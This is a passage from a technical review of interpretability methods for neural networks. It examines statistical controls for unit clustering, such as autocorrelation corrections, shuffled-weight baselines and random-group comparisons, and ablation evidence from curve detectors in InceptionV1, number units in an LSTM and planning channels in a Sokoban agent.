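With φ = 0.95, the second fraction is 1.9025 / 0.0975, or about 19.5. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation is √(19.5 / 1,000), or about 0.14. The usual formula, which assumes independent steps, gives 0.03. The 1,000 steps carry about as much information about the correlation as 51 independent ones.

A naive test at the 5% level calls any correlation beyond ±0.062 significant. This is how often it would be wrong for unrelated signals over 1,000 steps:

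| φ | Standard deviation of r | Equivalent number of independent steps | Unrelated pairs that pass a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 600 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 220 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 51 | 66% |

A layer of 128 cells has 8,128 pairs. If the cells were all independent with φ = 0.95, about 5,300 pairs would pass. A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests doesn't solve the problem. It divides 5% by 8,128, which raises the cutoff to about 0.14, but that is only one standard deviation for these signals, so about 2,500 pairs would still pass. A clustering algorithm could then group cells based on these accidental correlations.

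The cells may change even more slowly than this. A cell that tracks a quotation for 230 characters needs a forget gate of about 0.997, as calculated earlier. At φ = 0.997, 1,000 steps are equivalent to only about three independent ones.

Shifting each unit's activity by its own random number of time steps breaks the alignment between units. Values pushed off the end move to the beginning, so 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 shifted by two becomes 5, 6, 1, 2, 3, 4. Each signal still changes as slowly as before, except for a jump where the original end meets the original beginning. The correlations between many shifted copies show how large r can become by chance. For the cells with φ = 0.95, about 95% of these correlations would lie within ±0.27.

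Time shifts also have weaknesses. If two units both repeat every four frames, like many in the video-marking agent described earlier, a shift of four or eight frames leaves them aligned. Time shifts also cannot distinguish a specific connection between two units from a tendency of both to change over time. Two units that rise steadily during every episode will correlate much more than their shifted copies, even if one tracks elapsed time and the other tracks the agent's distance from its starting point.

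To test whether two units are correlated only because they share a time course, one can correlate the first unit's activity in one episode with the second unit's activity in another episode of the same length. If the correlation is just as high, the shared time course is enough to explain it. Recording more episodes also helps, because separate episodes are closer to being independent. It would take about 20 recordings of 1,000 steps to reach the precision that the usual formula gives for one recording.

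### Untrained networks and shuffled weights

Running the same inputs through an untrained network with the same architecture shows which groups exist before learning. The small digit classifiers described earlier had about as many clusters before training as after it.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compared trained networks with untrained ones and with networks whose weights they had shuffled. Their method clusters units using the weights alone, so it needs no images. They set the strength of the link between two units in neighbouring layers to the absolute value of the weight between them. For two convolutional channels, they summed the absolute weights in the part of the filter that connects them. Spectral clustering then divided the network into 12 clusters, which could span several layers.

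They scored each division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

```
n-cut = Σ over clusters of (links that leave the cluster / links attached to its units)
```

A link inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. A cluster whose internal links total 8 and whose outgoing links total 4 therefore contributes 4 / (16 + 4), or 0.2, to the n-cut. If the links were unrelated to the clusters, about eleven twelfths of each cluster's links would leave it, and the 12 clusters would have an n-cut of about 11. Small untrained convolutional networks had n-cuts between 10.90 and 10.95.

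Any unevenness in the weights makes a network easier to divide, so a trained network could score lower than an untrained one simply because training produced a few very large weights. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times (100 times for the ImageNet networks). Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but changes which units they connect.

| Networks | Easier to divide than untrained networks? | Easier to divide than shuffled ones? |
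|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small images of digits or clothes | Yes, except with L1 regularisation and pruning | More so with dropout, less so with L1 or L2 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, unpruned | No | Typically not |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned | Yes, except with L2 alone | Only with dropout, alone or combined with L2 |
| Six ImageNet classifiers | – | Yes, each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles |

Pruning here means removing up to 90% of the weights after most of the training. The ImageNet networks gave the most consistent results, but these don't extend to smaller versions of the same architecture, since the unpruned VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 typically failed both tests. The results for fully connected networks with L2 regularisation also require some caution. Some of these networks had an n-cut near zero, apparently because a few small groups of units had become disconnected from the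 rest, and the researchers retrained those networks until their n-cut was well above zero.

In a pruned network, the pattern of surviving connections might be enough to create the clusters, whatever their weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tested this by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which leaves the pattern intact. The trained networks were easier to divide than these shuffled ones, so the placement of the weights mattered. But networks with only their non-zero weights shuffled were easier to divide than networks with all their weights shuffled, so the pattern of connections accounted for some of the effect. It accounted for much more in networks trained with dropout.

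Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of two narrow digits side by side. In the first task, both digits were of the same class, and the network had to identify it. In the second, the digits were usually different, and the network had to add them and report the last digit of the sum. The second task favours processing the halves separately before combining them. Compared with shuffled versions of themselves, networks trained on the second task were easier to divide than those trained on the first, but their n-cuts were not lower. A comparison with untrained networks alone would have missed this difference.

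### Do other training runs produce the same units?

A group that appears in only one training run may still be important in that network, but it would be wrong to present it as typical of the architecture or the task. Checking other runs is hard because channel 12 in one network has no particular relation to channel 12 in another.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, each from different random weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly. The researchers correlated every channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another, over the same photographs and positions, to find each channel's best match.

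| Convolutional layer | Channels with no match above 0.5 in the other network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Some channels in the first layer had almost perfect counterparts, while the best match for others had a correlation of only about 0.3. Correlation might have missed nonlinear relations, so the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects those. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

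The matching rule affects the result. Suppose channels A and B in one network have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with channel P in another, and 0.2 and 0.3 with channel Q. If partners can be reused, A and B both match best with P. If each partner can be used only once, pairing A with P and B with Q gives the highest total correlation, but B's correlation falls to 0.3. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when networks have different numbers of channels for the same thing, such as six for faces in one network and five in the other. The sixth face channel is then paired with an almost unrelated channel.

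A channel without a match may also correspond to a combination of channels in the other network. Li and colleagues trained a simple model to predict each channel in one network from a weighted sum of channels in the other, with a penalty that favoured using only a few. On average, the model used 4.7 channels for each prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, and it was almost as accurate as when it used all of them. So the two networks seem to have learned much of the same information in these layers but divided it among their channels differently. Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

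They then clustered the first-layer channels of both networks together, using the prediction weights as similarities. Most of the smallest clusters contained one channel from each network. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the similarity between any two channels from the same network was zero, so the first channels to join had to come from different networks. The larger clusters, in which several channels from each network helped to predict one another, are more informative.

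A test of whether a group recurs should therefore compare what the groups respond to as a whole, rather than look for a match for each member. Two untrained networks would be a useful baseline, because the responses of random filters to the same photographs also correlate to some extent. The 2025 clustering of mouse neurons described earlier avoided the matching problem because each training run grouped the same biological neurons. Kazanskii's 2026 correlation groups still need to be tested for whether they recur.

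### Comparing groups with random groups

The controls so far test whether groups exist. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) also tests whether the units in a group do something together. It compares each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They used small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, a VGG with 13 convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks were ready-made, and they trained five copies of each of the others. They clustered the units in four ways, using either weights or activations, and either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They divided a whole network into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. If a cluster covered several layers, they tested the part in each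 layer separately.

The weight-based clusters used the same links as those of Filan and colleagues. For the others, the researchers first reduced each channel's map to its L1 norm. They then measured the similarity of two units as the square of their Spearman correlation, computed before the nonlinearity removed negative values. Squaring removes the sign, so negatively correlated units can join the same group.

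They measured four things for every group:

- **Accuracy drop:** how much accuracy the network loses when they ablate the whole group.
- **Class range:** the largest drop for any class minus the smallest. If ablation costs 12 points on trucks and 2 on cats, and every other class falls in between, the range is 10 points.
- **Visualisation score:** how strongly a single generated image can excite the whole group.
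- **Output entropy:** how undecided the classifier is about that image. A low value suggests that the group favours a particular class.

The random groups control for size, which matters because removing more units usually does more damage, but they can still differ from the real groups in other ways. If 24 of a layer's 64 channels never activate and the clustering step leaves them out, a random group of eight drawn from all 64 would contain three inactive channels on average. Even a meaningless group of eight active channels would then tend to do more damage when removed. The random groups should therefore come from the same pool of units as the real ones. Differences between very large groups are hard to detect because the groups overlap so much. Two groups of 40 from a layer of 64 share 25 channels on average.

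### How some groups can matter when the typical one does not

With 19 random groups, a real group can take any of 20 ranks. Hod and colleagues turned each rank into a percentile, from 0.025 for a group that beats all 19 random ones to 0.975 for a group that loses to all of them. They combined the n percentiles in a network into what they call the Fisher statistic:

```
F = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p_i)
```

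If all 20 ranks are equally common, F is 0.98. A group that ranks above every random group contributes 3.69 to the average, and one that ranks below them all contributes 0.03. A few exceptional groups can therefore raise F a lot, even if most groups rank poorly. If half the groups ranked first and half ranked last, F would be 1.86.

The effect measure compares a group's score x with the average score μ of its random groups, and then averages the result over all the groups:

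```
effect = 2x / (x + μ)
```

It is 1 if a group's score equals the average score of its random groups, 0 if the group's score is zero, and close to 2 if the group's score is many times that average.

In a hypothetical test, ten groups of neurons are each compared with 19 random groups, whose removal lowers the network's accuracy by 2 points on average. Removing any one of three groups lowers accuracy by 6 points, more than removing any of its random counterparts does. Removing any one of the other seven lowers accuracy by 1 point, less than removing 15 of its 19 random counterparts does.

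| | Percentile | Contribution to F | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three strong groups | 0.025 | 3.69 | 1.50 |
| Each of the seven weak groups | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Average of all ten | – | 1.29 | 0.92 |

The Fisher statistic is well above 0.98 even though the average effect is below 1. This is because the clustering found a larger number of highly important groups than chance would, but most of its groups were less important than random ones.

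The layer-by-layer activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 VGG showed a similar split:

| Measure | Fisher statistic (0.98 under chance) | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation score | 2.67 | 1.379 |
| Accuracy drop | 1.56 | 0.956 |
| Class range | 1.03 | 0.695 |

The first two Fisher statistics are significantly above chance, and the third is not. Some groups were unusually important to accuracy, but there is no good evidence that they were important to particular classes. The results were much the same with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16.

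Chance alone tends to put the effect measure below 1, which makes it harder to interpret. Suppose the accuracy drop for a random group is either 0 or 4 points, equally often. The average drop is 2 points, so a group with no drop has an effect of 0 and a group with a 4-point drop has an effect of 1.33. Groups chosen entirely at random would then have an average effect of 0.67. An effect of 0.956 for the accuracy drop is therefore not clear evidence that the average group mattered less than a random one, and the 0.695 for class range may not be unusual either. In the three-and-seven example, the average drop was 2.5 points, which is more than for the random groups, although the effect measure was only 0.92.

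Results were broadly similar in other networks. The Fisher statistic for the accuracy drop was significantly above chance in almost every condition. In VGG-16, the average effect was above 1 for all four kinds of clustering, from 1.063 to 1.205, while in ResNet18 it was slightly below 1 for all four. The class range was rarely above chance, and in VGG-16 it was consistently lower for the real groups than for random ones. So if the groups have particular functions, these don't seem to correspond to single classes. A group might instead handle a feature such as fur or wheels, but these measures can't identify that feature.

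### Are the groups easy to excite because of how they were chosen?

The visualisation score gave the strongest result in the CIFAR-10 VGG. Its effect of 1.379 corresponds to a single image exciting the real groups about 2.2 times as strongly as the random ones. This result is partly circular, because the algorithm grouped units whose activity was correlated, and such units are easier to excite with one image.

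We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose each unit computes a weighted sum of independent pixels, and every unit's weights and every image have length 1. The largest total activation of m units that all have a correlation of r with one another is

```
√( m + m × (m − 1) × r )
```

For ten units this is 3.2 if they are uncorrelated and 7.4 if r is 0.5, which is 2.3 times as high. The calculation doesn't require the units to do a job together or the network to have been trained. So a ratio of about 2 could result from the choice of groups alone, although real channels are not simple weighted sums. In Hod and colleagues' experiment, the clustering and the visualisation score even used the same quantity, the L1 norm of each channel's activations before the nonlinearity.

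Hod and colleagues discuss the related concern that their groups might consist of redundant units, or near-copies of one another. They give two reasons to think redundancy does not explain everything.

**Clusters based on weights scored about as well overall.** They should be less prone to both problems because they never used activations. In VGG-19, clustering by layer gave a Fisher statistic of 2.23 for the visualisation score, compared with 2.01 for clusters based on activations. In the CIFAR-10 VGG, however, the layer-by-layer weight clusters scored 1.00, which is about what chance would produce, while the activation clusters scored 2.67. The weight clusters are therefore a good answer to the two problems for VGG-19, but a weak one for the CIFAR-10 VGG, the network with the most striking result. Clusters based on weights also aren't completely free of the problem, because channels that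 receive strong connections from the same earlier channels will often be active together.

**Networks without regularisation also had important and coherent groups.** Dropout and L2 regularisation encourage redundancy, so networks trained without them should have less of it. However, the paper gives the same figures for these networks in its ablation and visualisation results, apart from one extra decimal place, so at least one set is probably a copying error. If the figures belong to the visualisation results, the effect for layer-by-layer activation clusters fell from 1.379 with regularisation to 1.049 without it, which would suggest that redundancy explains much of the original effect. If they belong to the ablation results, the effect rose from 0.956 to 1.049, which would support the researchers' answer for accuracy but not for visualisation.

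The accuracy drop is less circular, because the researchers measured it on test images that they had not used for clustering. Redundancy can still affect it. If eight units carry four signals, with two copies of each, ablating a cluster made of both copies of a signal always removes that signal. A random pair contains both copies of a signal only one time in seven, so ablating random pairs usually does little damage. The network does depend on the cluster in this case, but the cluster's two units do the same job rather than dividing the labour.

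A fairer control for the visualisation score would match random groups to the real ones in average correlation as well as size. If the real groups still scored higher, correlation alone couldn't explain the difference. Running the whole procedure on untrained networks would also help, because any advantage the groups had there would come from the method.

Another useful test is to try the method on a network in which we know what the groups should be. Hod and colleagues did this with the two side-by-side digits. Almost all the groups they found in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups of the same size. So the clustering can find groups with different functions when the task favours them, though most tasks don't divide so neatly.

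### Silencing groups in recurrent networks

One recurrent network with 256 units learned 20 short tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to monkeys. Some tasks required it to respond in the direction of a stimulus, some in the opposite direction, and others required it to compare two stimuli or remember one during a delay. An extra input indicated the current task.

The researchers grouped the units by task variance, which is how much a unit's response varies between the conditions of a task. If a unit's activity is 0.2 for stimuli on the left and 0.8 for stimuli on the right, its variance is 0.09. If its activity is the same for both, its variance is 0, however high the activity is. A second unit with the opposite preference, 0.8 and 0.2, also has a variance of 0.09. The two units would have a correlation of −1 on this task, but their variances give the clustering algorithm no way to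 distinguish them. The groups therefore consist of units whose responses vary in the same tasks, whatever the units prefer. The researchers divided each unit's variances by its largest one, then used k-means, which found about 15 clusters.

They then silenced one cluster at a time. Without one of the clusters, the network did worse mainly on tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Silencing either of two other clusters damaged decisions that depended on one of the two kinds of stimulus. This pattern is a partial control, because a cluster's size might explain how much damage silencing it does, but not why different clusters affect different tasks. A random group would probably contain units from several clusters, so silencing it would do some damage to many tasks.

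Learning these tasks may not require clusters. The researchers trained 256 networks with every combination of several design choices, and those that learned all 20 tasks had from 2 to 30 clusters, the minimum and maximum the algorithm could return. The choice of nonlinearity affected the number of clusters most. More than 80% of the networks with a nonlinearity that can rise without limit had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with one that levels off had two, and since two was the minimum, some of these may have had no real clusters. Training on the tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning, also produced units that were much more mixed than in the original network.

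Later work uses several different comparisons:

- *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* looked at what silencing does to the network's activity as well as its performance. One cluster affected only tasks with a delayed response. In two memory tasks, silencing it disrupted activity during the response but not while the stimulus was present.
- *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* silenced clusters during separate periods of a memory task. Silencing a cluster associated with stimuli impaired performance when it happened during the stimulus. Comparing the same cluster at different times keeps its size and membership fixed, which no random group can do.
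- *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also left only one cluster active and silenced the others. This tests whether a cluster can do a job alone, which is closer to the definition of specialisation that Béna and Goodman use.
- *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed task variance in 20 networks but silenced clusters in one representative network, and compared it with the intact network. That comparison can show that a cluster matters, but not that it matters more than the same number of other units.
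- *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* used groups of ten LSTM units whose cell states best predicted one of two kinds of action. Its control was the ten units that predicted both kinds worst. Those units were probably less important than average, so a difference between the groups would be easier to find than with ten random units.

### When does a task need separate populations?

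Alexis Dubreuil asked when a recurrent network needs distinct populations of units. According to World Wide's *population structure*, the abstract of his 2022 talk, networks with a fully random population structure can perform many tasks, but tasks that require a network to change how it maps inputs to outputs need several populations.

The analysis uses networks with low-rank connections. In the simplest case, rank one, the connection from unit j to unit i is m_i × n_j, so each unit has one number for what it sends and one for what it receives. A single variable then summarises the units' recurrent activity, however many units there are. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* explains that the rank of the connections sets the number of such variables, while the number of populations limits what the network can compute with them. *Shaping dynamics with multiple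 populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single population strongly restricts the possible dynamics, but that with enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any dynamical system with R variables.

A small example shows why a flexible task might need more than one population. Suppose the evidence from colour is 2 and the evidence from motion is −3. The network should answer "yes" to a positive total, but a cue tells it which kind of evidence to use. With one population, the cue can only turn all the units up or down together. The total is then −1 multiplied by some positive number, so the answer is "no" in both cases. With two populations, the cue can turn them down separately:

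| Cue | Strength of colour population | Strength of motion population | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use colour | 1 | 0.1 | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 |
| Use motion | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 − 3 = −2.8 |

Turning populations up and down in this way is the mechanism that Dubreuil's abstract describes.

Another control applies to the network's connections rather than its activity. Researchers can draw new connections for every unit from a single distribution that matches the overall statistics of the original connections, then test the new network on the task. If it still performs well, the task doesn't depend on separate populations, even if the original network's activity formed clear clusters. If it fails, they can redraw the connections with two populations, then three, and so on until performance recovers. These populations differ in their patterns of connections, so they may not match groups based on correlated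 activity or task variance.

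## Testing what a channel or cell does by intervening on it

Researchers test what a channel or cell does by changing one thing and checking whether the result matches a prediction. Changing the input tests what drives the unit, changing its activation tests what depends on it, and changing the weights tests an explanation of how it works. If silencing a group of units lowers performance, the network relies on something in that group.

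### Ways to change an activation

| Intervention | What it removes or adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Removes everything the unit contributes | The unit may never be at zero in normal use |
| Set to the mean | Removes the unit's variation between inputs | The mean may fall between the values that the unit normally takes |
| Reset the memory | Removes only what the unit carried over from earlier steps | The current input may restore some of it |
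| Swap in the activation from another input | Replaces information about one input with information about another | The new value may not fit with the rest of the layer |
| Set to a chosen value | Adds a signal whose effect the researcher has predicted | A large value may have effects that the unit never normally has |

Zeroing is the simplest of these, but zero isn't always neutral. Suppose a unit's activation x is 4 on half of all images and 6 on the rest, and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, 3 − x). The second unit is normally 0 on every image, but zeroing the first unit raises it to 3, so it starts to affect the output. If accuracy then drops, the cause may be this unnatural activity rather than the loss of the first unit's information.

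Setting the first unit to its mean of 5 would avoid the problem, because the second unit would stay at 0. But the mean can be unnatural too. If a unit is at −1 after a singular noun and 1 after a plural one, its mean is 0, a value the unit might normally take only before the first noun.

In a recurrent network, a unit's value comes partly from the previous step and partly from the current input. If a unit's value is 1, with 0.7 from memory and 0.3 from the current input, zeroing the unit leaves 0, while resetting its memory leaves 0.3. Resetting the memory of an essential unit can therefore have little effect if the current input is enough to recompute the unit's value.

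### Why the size of a drop can mislead

Backup units can make an important unit look unimportant. Suppose the score for the correct answer is 10, and unit A contributes 4 of that. If unit B normally contributes 0 and contributes 3 when A is silent, ablating A lowers the score only to 9.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports this kind of compensation in a language model. Some neurons normally contributed nothing to the model's true-or-false verdict, or worked against it. When the researchers ablated a core neuron, these neurons began to support the verdict, and did so more as the ablation became stronger. Control neurons showed no such change.

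Ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is, because removing almost anything may break a network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an experiment that divided the weights of three image classifiers into ten intervals by size, ablated the neurons in one interval at a time and then retrained the network. Without the neurons in the highest interval, two ResNets stayed at chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 (about 10%) even after 20 passes through the training images. After the other ablations, accuracy recovered and sometimes exceeded its original level.

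The paper concludes that the high-weight neurons are irreplaceable, but the ablation may have stopped the network from learning at all, since a ResNet trained for that long from random weights would normally do far better than chance. The paper also describes the final accuracy as the baseline from its random ablations. Taken literally, this would mean that removing random neurons did just as much damage.

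The three cases below combine interventions with other evidence, which makes them less dependent on the size of any one drop.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten units in 3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. Generated images suggested that each unit detects curves of a particular orientation. The images still contained curves when the researchers added a diversity term, so the units are less likely to be polysemantic.

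They examined one of the units, number 379, in the most detail. It is active at about 11% of positions in photographs, and strong activations are rare. The researchers sampled images from the whole range, including the negative values that the nonlinearity would normally set to zero:

| Activation of unit 379 | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Clear curves that match the generated image |
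| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or images without arcs |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. His labels matched the activations well for images that activated the unit strongly. But most images activate it weakly or not at all, and there are so many of these that they include most of the curves.

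The researchers therefore weighted each image by its activation. If 90 images have an activation of 1 and ten have an activation of 10, the ten make up 10% of the images but 53% of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation. The researchers attribute much of the rest to subtle curves that Cammarata missed and to noisy images.

The researchers had some evidence for the missed curves. Before the nonlinearity, a unit's value is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so one can calculate each earlier unit's contribution. For example, activations of 5 and 2 with weights of 3 and −4 contribute 15 and −8. They generated pictures from these contributions, and many showed faint curves in images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. However, the earlier units mainly detect lines and simpler curves, so pictures made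 from them would probably contain some curves anyway.

**Synthetic images** are a stronger test, because the experimenter controls what they contain. Many of the photographs that excite unit 379 most are of clocks, so photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks. The researchers drew plain curves with different orientations and curvatures, and some raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

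To test whether the unit responded to any shape with a suitable orientation, the researchers also drew angles. These activated the unit less than curves did, and rounding the corner increased the activation. Barely visible changes in a synthetic curve could change the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the unit's general behaviour better than its exact response to a given image.

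A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one property of the input, here orientation. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve detector, its activation gradually fell while the detector for the next orientation became more active. This supports the claim that the units form a family, with each unit responding to the same shape at a different orientation.

The weights show how the network builds its curve detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the five-by-five grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the later unit is most active when the earlier unit detects small pieces of curve all along that shape. Other weights connect the curve detectors to units in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and other curved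 shapes.

If this explanation is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector without training. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the resulting detectors with the originals on synthetic curves and found similar responses across a range of orientations and radii.

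The rebuilt detectors are good evidence that the researchers understood the main part of the mechanism, because a merely plausible story about the pictures would be unlikely to produce working weights. But different weights can produce similar responses, and the trained network has many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

This evidence is stronger on what the curve detectors respond to than on how much the classifier depends on them. Olah describes a test of whether the network depends on a different unit, one that detects the heads and necks of dogs facing right. Without that unit, the network misclassified animals facing right. The error was specific and predictable, so general damage to the network is a poor explanation for it.

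Later work suggests that the family includes more than the ten units. The tuning curves had gaps at some orientations, and Cammarata and colleagues thought that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, might partly fill them.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the same layer. Some of the resulting features matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. The autoencoder also split one double-curve unit into two single-curve features and a smaller double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps most features inactive, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This suggests that the double-curve feature was at least partly an artefact of the autoencoder's settings. Since the additional curve features are spread over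 several units, ablating the ten best-known units would probably not remove all curve detection from the layer.

### Number units in an LSTM

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied how an LSTM makes a verb agree with its subject. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must be singular because "boy" is singular, even though the nearest noun, "cars", is plural. The network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no special training in agreement.

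The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of structure and number. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
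|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets… | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet… | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets… | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet… | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| Natural sentences, mixed structures | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

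A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%. Removing unit 776 impaired agreement only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 impaired it only with singular ones. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The last row shows that the researchers would have missed unit 988 if they had used only the mixed sentences.

They then plotted the cell state and gates of both units over the sentence. For unit 988 and a singular subject, the activity was roughly as follows:

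1. At "boy", the input gate opens and the cell state becomes strongly negative, below −1.
2. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate mostly stays closed, so the plural noun doesn't overwrite the stored value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value affects the choice of verb.

Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. This helps explain why the damage is one-sided. When the subject is plural, unit 988 stores little, so setting it to zero changes little. The connections to the output layer are also consistent with this, because both units have clearly different weights to singular and plural verbs. The researchers report replicating their main findings in networks with different starting weights and settings.

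No single ablation, however, did much harm on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" or "the boy probably greets the guy". The network does store number in these sentences, but several units store it at once, so ablating one of them has little effect.

To show this, the researchers trained a simple decoder to read the subject's number from all the network's units except 776 and 988. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random plural example above a random singular one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the decoder always ranks them the wrong way round. The AUC was high just after the subject but fell to about 0 at a second noun with the opposite number, because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

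The researchers identified ten of these short-range units. Silencing all ten together significantly reduced accuracy on the easy sentences, compared with silencing random sets of ten units (1,000 sets were tested). So ablating units one at a time found the two long-range units but missed the short-range ones, because the short-range units could replace one another.

Another unit, 1150, may control when the number units store and release their information. The researchers found it by looking for units whose activity predicted how deeply each word was nested in the sentence's structure. Its activity rises between the subject and the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even if another verb comes in between. It also has unusually strong weights to the gates of the number units. While it is active, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep what they have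 stored.

The ablation evidence for unit 1150 is weaker. Silencing all the structure-tracking units together reduced accuracy on most of the difficult sentences more than silencing random sets did, but that result can't be attributed to unit 1150 specifically. Silencing unit 1150 alone did not have the consistent effect that silencing either number unit had. Other units may partly replace it, or its role may be smaller than the plots and weights suggest. One could test its role by holding it at a low value between the subject and the verb, then checking whether the second noun overwrites the number units.

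### Planning in a Sokoban player

The ConvLSTM network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied plays Sokoban on boards of ten by ten squares with four boxes. It has three layers of 32 channels, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. The researchers grouped its 96 hidden-state channels by inspecting them, without a clustering algorithm:

| Label | Number of channels | What the channels seem to mark |
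|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in a particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The same for the agent |
| Combined path | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups are the 59 "path channels". To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the current positions of objects and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box channels, 0.51 for agent channels and 0.48 for combined ones. It was still 0.40 for the unlabelled channels, so some of these may carry part of the plan. One of them has the note "some box-left-moves?"

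Many of the maps were also shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The researchers corrected this before displaying them. Without the correction, an accurate path could look wrong.

Activity plots suggested that short-term path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term channels predict later moves, up to the end of the episode. The difference matters when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The researchers aligned such cases to the moment of the first move and averaged the activations. A long-term channel marked the second move well before the first move took place, but the short-term channel for the second move became active only after the first.

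The weights may explain this. Until the first move is over, its short-term channel suppresses the short-term channels for other directions at the same square. The suppression then ends, and the long-term channel can pass on its plan. Clustering by correlation might therefore have separated these channels, as in the earlier example of dogs facing left and right.

**Resetting the memory**, the test described in the first section, showed how much the network needs the path channels to carry information from one step to the next. The drops below are relative to the intact network's solve rate. The last column shows what they would mean if the intact network solved 60 of every 100 levels:

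| Channels reset | Drop in solve rate | Levels solved, if the intact network solved 60 |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 25 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | 54 |
| A random 37 path channels | 41.3% | 35 |

The last two rows compare groups of equal size, and intervening on the path channels did about four times as much damage. This is good evidence that these channels hold most of the stored plan. It doesn't show that the other 37 channels are unimportant, since they include the eight next-action channels, which the network needs to choose a move but can largely recompute at each step. Setting them to zero permanently might have been much more harmful.

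The researchers also replaced the values in different parts of the ConvLSTM with their means, across all three layers. Doing this to the forget gate reduced the solve rate by only 2.7%, and doing it to the cell state reduced it by 21.3%. Doing it to any other gate, or to the hidden state, left the network unable to solve any level. The two smaller drops suggest that this network keeps most of its plan in the hidden state, unlike the number units, which rely on the cell state. The drops of 100% are harder to interpret, because they don't distinguish a part that stores the plan from one that the network needs for any computation at all.

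The researchers tested the labels more directly by steering the agent. On 10,000 moves, they edited the channels to try to make the agent choose a different action from the one it was about to take. An edit might strengthen "left" and weaken "right" at the square with the box. They compared the results with those from earlier probes, simple models trained to predict future moves from the network's activations.

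| What the researchers edited | Agent took the intended action |
|---|---|
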